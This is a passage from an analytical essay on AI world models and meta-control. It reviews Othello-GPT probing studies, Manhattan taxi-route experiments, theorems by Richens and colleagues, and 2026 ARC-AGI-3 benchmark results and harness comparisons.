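System M's functions may not need to be built into the architecture. Developers run language models inside a harness, the software that controls a model's inputs, memory and permitted actions. Some harnesses already make the kind of decisions that Dupoux and colleagues assign to System M.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) presents the watcher, one component of an agent framework, as a concrete version of System M. The watcher counts how often agents have to retry a step or pass it on, and stops the run when the count gets too high. This rule is based on evidence that failed runs involve more such decisions than successful ones, with averages of 9.4 and 7.3 in one set of planning tasks. Stopping runs is useful but is a small part of System M's job. The paper also matches Systems A and B to low- and high-compute processing,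 which is closer to Kahneman's distinction than to the one in the original proposal.

Zhao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Memory, Learning to Meta-Control*, give a controller more to decide. Before each task, it reads eight numbers describing how relevant, reliable and mixed the agent's retrieved memories are, plus a constant. It then chooses whether the language model works without memories or receives records of similar tasks, general advice, or new advice written from those records. The result of the task updates the controller, while the language model's parameters stay fixed.

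In one example, a user planning a conference first says June and then corrects it to July. Records of earlier tasks contained an instruction to hold users to their first statement, so the model kept June. When the controller selected general advice about contradictions instead, the model used July.

On a benchmark of software repairs, GPT-5.2 solved 52.8 per cent of tasks at the first attempt without memories and 55.0 per cent when it always received both kinds of memory. It solved 64.8 per cent with the controller deciding when to use them. Across four benchmarks and four language models, the controller gave the best results in 11 of 16 combinations.

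Zhao and colleagues also froze the controller halfway through each series of tasks while the memories continued to grow. First-attempt success fell by 0.6 to 5.5 percentage points. The drop is only weak evidence against a System M that never learns, because the frozen controller had practised on only half a series, whereas evolution would shape System M over many lifetimes. The controller also depends on prompt feedback, and Zhao and colleagues warn that an abrupt change in the tasks could leave it out of date.

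Software has also begun to take over some of the engineers' work on training and improvement. *AI Training Manager* (2026) monitors a training run and corrects it within set limits. In *FreeEvolve* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code gets one instruction file, five machines and 24 hours, and decides how many inner improvement runs to launch and how long each should last. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) describes agents that rewrite another agent's harness. Human engineers still design the rewriting process, but the paper proposes adding an agent to improve it.

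These systems are the more serious challenge to the proposal. Dupoux and colleagues say that human researchers currently do the work of System M. General-purpose agents that took over this work would remove much of the reliance on people, without requiring a new architecture. That could be enough for a model that its developers retrain every few months. It would help less with a robot trying to open a jar whose lid turns the wrong way, because the robot has to notice the problem and start learning while still holding the jar.

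## Whether networks form world models without being built to

General intelligence requires a designed world model only if networks can't acquire one in some other way. The predictors in Ha and Schmidhuber's system and in JEPA are explicit world models, parts that engineers built and trained to predict what comes next. An implicit world model is information about how the environment works that a network without such a part learns because it helps with some other task. Even if a plain network forms a good enough implicit model, a dedicated module may still speed up learning or make planning easier.

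Good predictions alone don't prove that a network has such a model, since a large collection of shortcuts could produce them too.

### A board inside a network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict the next move in games of Othello. In this board game, two players take turns placing discs on 64 squares, and each move flips any line of the opponent's discs that it traps between two of the player's own. They gave the network, Othello-GPT, only lists of moves, without the board or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorisation can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent when they removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

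The test of whether the network kept track of the board used probes, small separate networks trained to predict from the activity of its units whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for similar probes on an untrained network.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted the network's activity until the probe classified one disc as the other colour, then let the network continue. Measured against the altered board, its predicted moves averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 for its original predictions. The method worked just as well for boards that can't occur in legal play, so the network wasn't recalling a similar position from training.

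These probes were networks with a hidden layer, and simpler linear probes got more than 20 per cent of squares wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe reaches over 99 per cent accuracy if discs are labelled "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. This is stronger evidence, because a linear probe can do little computation of its own. Nanda and colleagues could also change how the network represented a disc by adding a vector to its activity.

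The network seems to have some shortcuts as well as a world model. From about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appear in an earlier layer than the complete board does. Nanda and colleagues suggest that there are easier ways to find a legal move when few squares are empty.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, so the result isn't limited to one network.

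### Good directions from a bad map

A network can almost always choose legal moves and still have a poor model of the game. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a game in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

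They proposed two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same situation, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different situations, it should allow the continuations that distinguish them.

To apply these tests, they trained transformers on routes through Manhattan, using the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each example gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as north or east. Some networks learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes on a map with randomly altered distances, and some from random walks. All chose a legal next turn almost every time, and probes recovered the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time.

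The researchers then added detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one, always leaving a route to the destination. The table shows how often each network passed the first test and what share of its routes were valid.

| Training routes | Parameters | Training tokens | Same situation, same continuations | Valid with no detours | Valid with detours at 10% of turns | Valid with detours at 50% of turns |
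|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 89 million | 120 million | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | 1.5 billion | 1.7 billion | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 1.5 billion | 4.7 billion | 50% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

The first two networks gave excellent directions on their usual routes, but not when a detour forced them off. The second handled detours no better than the first, despite having about 17 times as many parameters and 14 times as much data. The third had the same number of parameters as the second and did far better. It also had nearly three times as much data, but the variety of its routes more likely explains the improvement.

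Even the network trained on random walks had an incoherent map. When Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the streets its routes implied, some ran in impossible directions or needed flyovers. A reconstruction from real routes, with errors added at the same rate, stayed much closer to Manhattan's actual streets, so occasional errors alone don't explain the network's incoherent map.

Two Othello networks from Li's experiments got very different results on the same tests. The network trained on random games passed and played almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did badly and failed as soon as detours began. Expert players reach only a small share of the possible positions, much as taxis on shortest routes cover only some of the routes the streets allow. However, the championship collection had only about 140,000 games, so the amount of data may also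 have mattered.

Large language models showed a similar weakness on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a single answer. But when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it allowed the same further clues after both only 21 per cent of the time. The test is strict, because a single difference counts as a failure. GPT-4 is also far weaker than the models of late 2026.

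Newer work has tried to correct the internal maps that networks learn by changing the training task. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) trained a network on the shortest routes through Manhattan to predict several turns ahead instead of one. The network became better at treating different routes to the same situation alike, but slightly worse at telling different situations apart. An additional training method largely removed this trade-off.

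Evidence from larger models of 2026 is less direct. The Qwen model that simulated its own environment could usually predict the results of its commands even before reinforcement learning on that task. It evidently had some implicit model of a computer, but its accuracy on single predictions can't show whether that implicit model is coherent.

### Orbits without gravity

A useful world model should also help with new tasks. To test this, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. They then trained it further, on a small set of examples, to output the force on a planet. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, those few examples should have been enough.

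Its force predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they found a different, meaningless law of gravity for each sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that this happened with a transformer the size of GPT-2 trained on as many as 20 billion tokens. The paper looks for the cause in the network's inductive biases, the kinds of pattern a learner favours when the data fit more than one.

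Vafa and colleagues found something similar in Othello. They adapted networks to small new tasks in which the answer depended only on the board. The networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal next moves. This is compatible with Li's editing experiments, because a network may use the board to choose moves while later training builds on a cruder summary of it.

The orbit network may have had no reason to learn about forces, since Kepler predicted the planets' positions very accurately in the seventeenth century without a law of gravity. That is a problem for the view that accurate prediction produces understanding by itself. It is less of a problem for Gwern's version of the scaling hypothesis, which relies on varied data, because a collection of orbits is very narrow.

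### Why coping with change requires a causal model

The experiments show what particular networks learned, while *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a result about every agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes, whatever its architecture or training.

They describe the world as a causal network of variables, with arrows from each cause to its direct effects and the probability of each variable's values given its causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value. The agent makes a single decision, and its regret is how far its expected reward falls short of the best possible.

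The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The decision affects the reward but none of the variables that determine it.
- The best decision depends on the probabilities in the world, so no single choice is always right.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place, but can't practise under the new conditions.
- Its regret is at most δ after every local intervention, meaning one that changes a variable without reference to the others, and after every random mixture of these.

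Someone who knows the reward function and sees only the agent's decisions can then work out the causal network for all the variables that influence the reward. If δ is zero, the result is exact except in a vanishingly small set of specially balanced worlds. If δ is small, the errors in the probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the network may lack some weak causal links.

The proof finds the point at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose an agent chooses boots or shoes for a walk. It scores 1 for boots on a muddy path or shoes on a dry one, and 0 otherwise. Let p be the unknown probability of mud if someone makes it rain. An experimenter makes it rain with probability q, and otherwise forces the path to be dry. The expected scores are:

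Boots: qp

Shoes: 1 − qp

Boots and shoes are equally good choices when q = 1/(2p). If the agent switches from shoes to boots at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. The experimenter can find the probability of mud without rain in a similar way, by mixing the intervention with one that forces the path to be muddy. If that probability is 0.1 rather than 0.8, rain causes mud. The full proof works backwards from the reward, one variable at a time, to recover every arrow and probability.

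This gives some support to people who want agents to train under changing conditions. Records of ordinary days show that rain and mud occur together, but not which causes the other. An agent with only those records can't be reliable under every intervention unless it makes further assumptions. Interventions supply the missing information, but static data can also supply some of it, because text often reports experiments or states what causes what.

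### Extracting a world model from an agent's choices

A second theorem concerns new goals instead of new conditions. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, all reachable from one another, and at least two actions. The agent sees the full state, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. They define a world model as an estimate of these probabilities, so a record of the current state, such as Othello-GPT's representation of the board, is not enough.

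A goal is a sequence of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Its depth, n, is the number of steps. Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each true probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can achieve longer goals.

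For example, suppose a robot can press a switch that opens a door 70 per cent of the time. A researcher who doesn't know this figure gives the robot the goal of turning left or right, then pressing the switch ten times, with the door closing after each attempt. If the robot turns left, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times, and if it turns right, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. The robot can't change how likely the door is to open, so it should turn in the direction that gives it the better chance of success.

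| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k openings | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Right |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | Right |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | Left |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Left |

The researcher raises k from zero and looks only at the first move. A perfect robot switches from right to left at k = 7. Subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts, 10, gives an estimate of 0.65, close to the true 0.7. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695.

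An imperfect robot gives a rougher estimate. If it needs only half the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.5), it might turn left as early as k = 6 or as late as k = 8, so the estimate could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.75. The general proof follows the same steps. A perfect agent switches at the median number of successes, which is always close to the average, and an imperfect one must switch somewhere nearby. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and result produces a complete world model.

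The agent doesn't have to learn about rare events. If the door opened only once in 1,000 attempts, the robot would turn left even at k = 0, and the researcher would learn only that the probability is low. An agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action may need no world model at all. Richens and colleagues prove that a researcher can learn nothing about the size of any particular probability from such an agent's choices, even if they are perfect. The agent needs to know only which action is best, and the same action can be best in very different worlds.

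They also tried the extraction on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each agent learned from 500 to 10,000 steps of random experience. With goals built from up to 50 repeated attempts, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the least experienced agents to 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which the theorem doesn't allow. But these agents had explicit world models and planned with them, so the experiment tests the extraction method, not whether an agent built without a world model would form one.

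### What the theorems leave open

The taxi networks don't contradict either theorem, because they were reliable at only one narrow task. The second theorem implies that a network with a badly wrong map must fail at some goals, and detours exposed such failures.

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free" path to general agents, meaning one that avoids learning a world model. They see this as a reason to build explicit world models. Their result is a reason to care about world models, but it doesn't favour putting them in a separate module. The theorems apply equally to a single undivided transformer, which would contain a world model if it became reliable enough, even if nobody had designed a part for it, so an advocate of scaling can accept both theorems.

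Both results establish what an already competent agent must have learned. They don't show that scaling up a network, or any particular kind of training, will produce such an agent. Richens and Everitt note that training across many environments rewards an agent for learning a causal model, but that it still can't learn one if its data don't contain the necessary information.

An agent may also contain a world model without planning with it. The extraction would work exactly as it does on the robot if the agent were just an enormous table listing the right first move for every state and goal, even though such a table simulates nothing. LeCun's proposal, by contrast, requires the agent to use its model to compare actions before choosing one. Nothing in the theorems suggests that competence requires this kind of planning, though planning may take much less training than learning every response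 separately.

The two theorems also differ in what the robot must know. To achieve new goals under fixed rules, it needs to know what its actions lead to. To cope with interventions on either of two things that always change together, it also needs to know which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues infer that adapting to new conditions takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in familiar ones.

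Real agents fall well short of the assumptions, since none is reliable after every possible intervention and most can't see the full state of their environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that handles fewer changes would still have learned part of the causal network. Their theorem covers agents that must detect a change themselves, since that is harder than being told about it, but it doesn't explain how an agent could detect one. The second theorem assumes that the environment's rules never change, so an agent whose world model was perfect yesterday may still need many attempts to discover that a switch now locks the door.

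## Tests in unfamiliar environments

A system can pass a test because it learned the task during the test or because it had already practised something similar. To measure learning, a test needs rules that are new to the system and no instructions that reveal them. It also needs results from people who were equally new to the task, and a score that counts how many actions the learning took. Without the action count, a system that tried every possible move would score as well as one that worked out the rules.

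The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built ARC-AGI-3 to meet these conditions. It set up its own game studio to make the test, which it describes in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The test has 135 small video games. The public can play 25, and the foundation keeps the other 110 private for testing. The private games are harder, and most of their rules don't appear in the public ones.

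### One game and its score

On each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or clicks a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and nobody tells the player the goal.

In a game code-named s5i5, clicking certain cells makes coloured parts grow, shrink or rotate. A new player has to find out which cells are controls, what each one does and what ends the level. The first level is easy, and later ones require the player to combine what they learned earlier.

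Ten members of the public tried each game for the first time. For each level, the human baseline h is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. If an AI agent takes a actions, its score for the level is

S = min(1.15, (h / a)²)

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 per cent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 per cent. The scoring rule used here follows the paper's text, which limits the score for a level to 115 per cent, but the paper's formula also squares that limit.

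The score for a game is a weighted average in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice and so on. Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of 10 actions, and an agent completes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions. Its level scores are 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, so its game score is

(1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) / 15 = 0.11

Even with perfect play on those three levels, the agent could not score more than 6/15, or 40 per cent.

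The foundation says that people can solve all the games, by which it means only that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the play logs that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

The ARC-AGI-3 score also doesn't account for how long a system thinks or how much training it has already had. Chollet's definition of intelligence would count that training against the system, so a high score is weaker evidence of intelligence in his sense than it looks.

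### From under 1 per cent to 100

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent. A few weeks later, the ARC Prize Foundation studied 160 attempts by two newer models, which did no better. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* calls one common failure "True Local Effect, False World Model", meaning that the models could identify what a single action did but drew the wrong conclusion about how the game worked.

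Scores then rose very quickly. In the table below, the standard-harness scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), and the two GPT-6 Astra scores come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one score per model without naming the harness.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
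|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI could finish the games.

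### What the two harnesses keep

The standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface. The model's visible reply carries over to the next turn, so the model can leave itself notes. But OpenAI found in July that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

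A provider adapter uses the memory features that a company builds for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's private reasoning from turn to turn and summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. When OpenAI made these two changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote about a sixth as much text.

The size of the effect makes sense for a system that learns within its context, since deleting part of the context deletes part of what it has learned. More reasoning doesn't make up for the loss. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the adapter and its reasoning effort set to "none", but 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and maximum effort.

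An odd result supports the same conclusion. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2 per cent at no reasoning effort but 17.5 per cent at low effort. Perhaps a model that can't reason privately does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

A model can't be scored alone, because some software has to show it the grid, pass on its moves and control what it remembers. The standard harness partly tests how well a model writes notes to itself. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with those notes. This is reasonable, but the adapter is closer to the conditions the human testers played under, since they kept their memories from one move to the next.

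Chollet takes a similar view of what is fair. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that any customer can use, if testers report both the settings and the cost. He rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

Most of the improvement between July and September came from the model, so the title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far. Constantin is right that the most widely quoted comparison, 99.9 per cent for GPT-6 Astra against 7.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, used a different harness for each model. But with the standard harness for both, the score still rose from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent. When GPT-5.6 Sol had the same kind of memory as GPT-6 Astra, it reached only 38.3 per cent, on easier games.

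### World models written during play

Schema, a harness described in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does more than preserve memory. It makes a language model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what has happened so far, correct it and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games with Schema. With the same parameters, it had scored 13 per cent in the standard harness.

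This is some of the best evidence in favour of an explicit world model, since nothing about the network changed. But Schema also reran any game that scored below 80 per cent, with more reasoning or a stronger model, and kept the better result. The public games are also a poor guide to the private ones. In an earlier trial, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 per cent on a version of one game and left it at 0 on another. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation released a harness that gets 100 per cent on the public games by replaying human moves.

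GPT-6 Astra wrote something similar without being told to. In s5i5 it recorded the length and direction of each coloured part, the coordinates of every control and a sequence of planned changes, using a shorthand it had made up. ARC Prize also tested the model in a harness called PRO-LONG, where it could run code. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find its way, then added one for combat and another to predict the patrols. A fourth program compared the predictions with what happened.

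A language model can evidently build an explicit world model in text or code while it plays a game, and discard it afterwards. LeCun wants a trained network to serve as the world model instead. A written model may well be better for a game on a grid, where the rules fit into a few lines of code. It is much less clear how to write one for the behaviour of a physical object such as a wet towel.

### Offline systems in ARC Prize 2026

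The foundation also runs an annual competition in which programs run on limited hardware without internet access. On 4 December 2026 it announced that four teams had passed 85 per cent on the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the player infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25 per cent. The previous year's best score was 24 per cent. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that this result cost about 20 cents per puzzle. The company Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent, but the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. Faisal credits the year's progress to symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation.

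*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the top-ranked systems. In ARC-AGI-3, its agents test a guess about the rules by trying a short series of actions. They save confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files, so they can still read them after their context fills up and restarts. The system never trains its parameters on the test games, although one version used parameters already improved by reinforcement learning. It scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours.

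Two smaller systems also show how much method matters when hardware is limited. A network with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69 per cent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard, while ARC Prize lists some general-purpose language models with lower scores, such as Reflection's Beam 1.0 at 23.5 per cent. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a system with no neural network, which searches for short programs that explain the examples. It solved 13.33 per cent of the public evaluation puzzles with about 30 seconds of processor time for each. Combined with the neural system that won in 2025, it reached 31.53 per cent on the competition leaderboard.

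But the highest scores came from larger networks. Frieder's system runs a compressed version of an open language model with 176 billion parameters, about as many as GPT-3. Tufa Labs won an interim prize in June with a model of 27 billion parameters, and ARC Prize (2026) reports that the team credited its result to better base models and the ability to see images. The team's hand-designed tools made the results worse. This is close to Sutton's bitter lesson, and it means that part of the winning method was a large training run done by someone else.

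### Beyond the benchmark

The games in ARC-AGI-3 are much more orderly than most tasks people do. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a definite end. ARC Prize says the benchmark doesn't represent the complexity of the real world.

Commercial video games are somewhat less controlled tests. OpenAI cites a run in which GPT-5.6 Sol won a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. Unlike ARC-AGI-3, the game involves chance. But it is a sequel, so the model may already have known a good deal about how this kind of game works.

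### What could explain the scores

The parameter counts of the leading models aren't public, so nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the rise from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent came from size. Size can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-6 Astra's results ranged from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent with the same parameters, depending on the harness and the reasoning effort.

Models could also practise on similar games. The foundation suspects that developers' training data covered its earlier puzzles thoroughly, intentionally or not. In one test, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the puzzles' colour code in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the test's name. Keeping the ARC-AGI-3 games private prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer could still generate thousands of games in the same style and train on those.

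Such practice would make the score weaker evidence of general ability, but the learning would still be real. The Adaptive Agent also learned to learn by training on a huge number of generated tasks, and few people would call that cheating. If GPT-6 Astra did the same, its success would be evidence for varied training environments more than for model size.

GPT-6 Astra's best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they finished.

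These results show that a system can learn an unfamiliar game without a purpose-built predictive network and without continuing to update its parameters. The better evidence is Frieder's system, an open language model that kept what it learned in its context and in ordinary files. GPT-6 Astra is weaker evidence because OpenAI doesn't publish its architecture. Several explanations for the results remain possible, including bigger models, more reinforcement learning, more varied training tasks and better use of memory. The harness comparisons isolate the effect of memory, because the model stays the same, but none of these scores separates the effects of the other three.

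People who favour scaling can fairly say that general-purpose models went from almost zero to a perfect score in eight months. OpenAI also notes that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics when it scored 7.8 per cent, which suggests that the low score reflected the harness as much as the model. According to Constantin, OpenAI then declared the start of the AGI era based on the 99.9 per cent score.

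The benchmark's designers don't accept that conclusion. In the spring, Chollet and his colleagues wrote that AI models can reason well only in fields they already know a lot about, whereas people have no such limit. GPT-6 Astra's play is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless the model had practised on similar games. ARC Prize now calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but not AGI. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

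Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of scaling, sees the result as support for his position. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, says that he has argued for symbolic world models for nearly a decade and that an OpenAI model now writes them. He has a point about the usefulness of such models, but his point about architecture is weaker, since there is no public sign that anyone built a separate part to produce them. His main question is how robust the ability is. A simple test would be to reverse one of the controls in s5i5 halfway through a level, without warning, and count the moves before the model corrects its notes.
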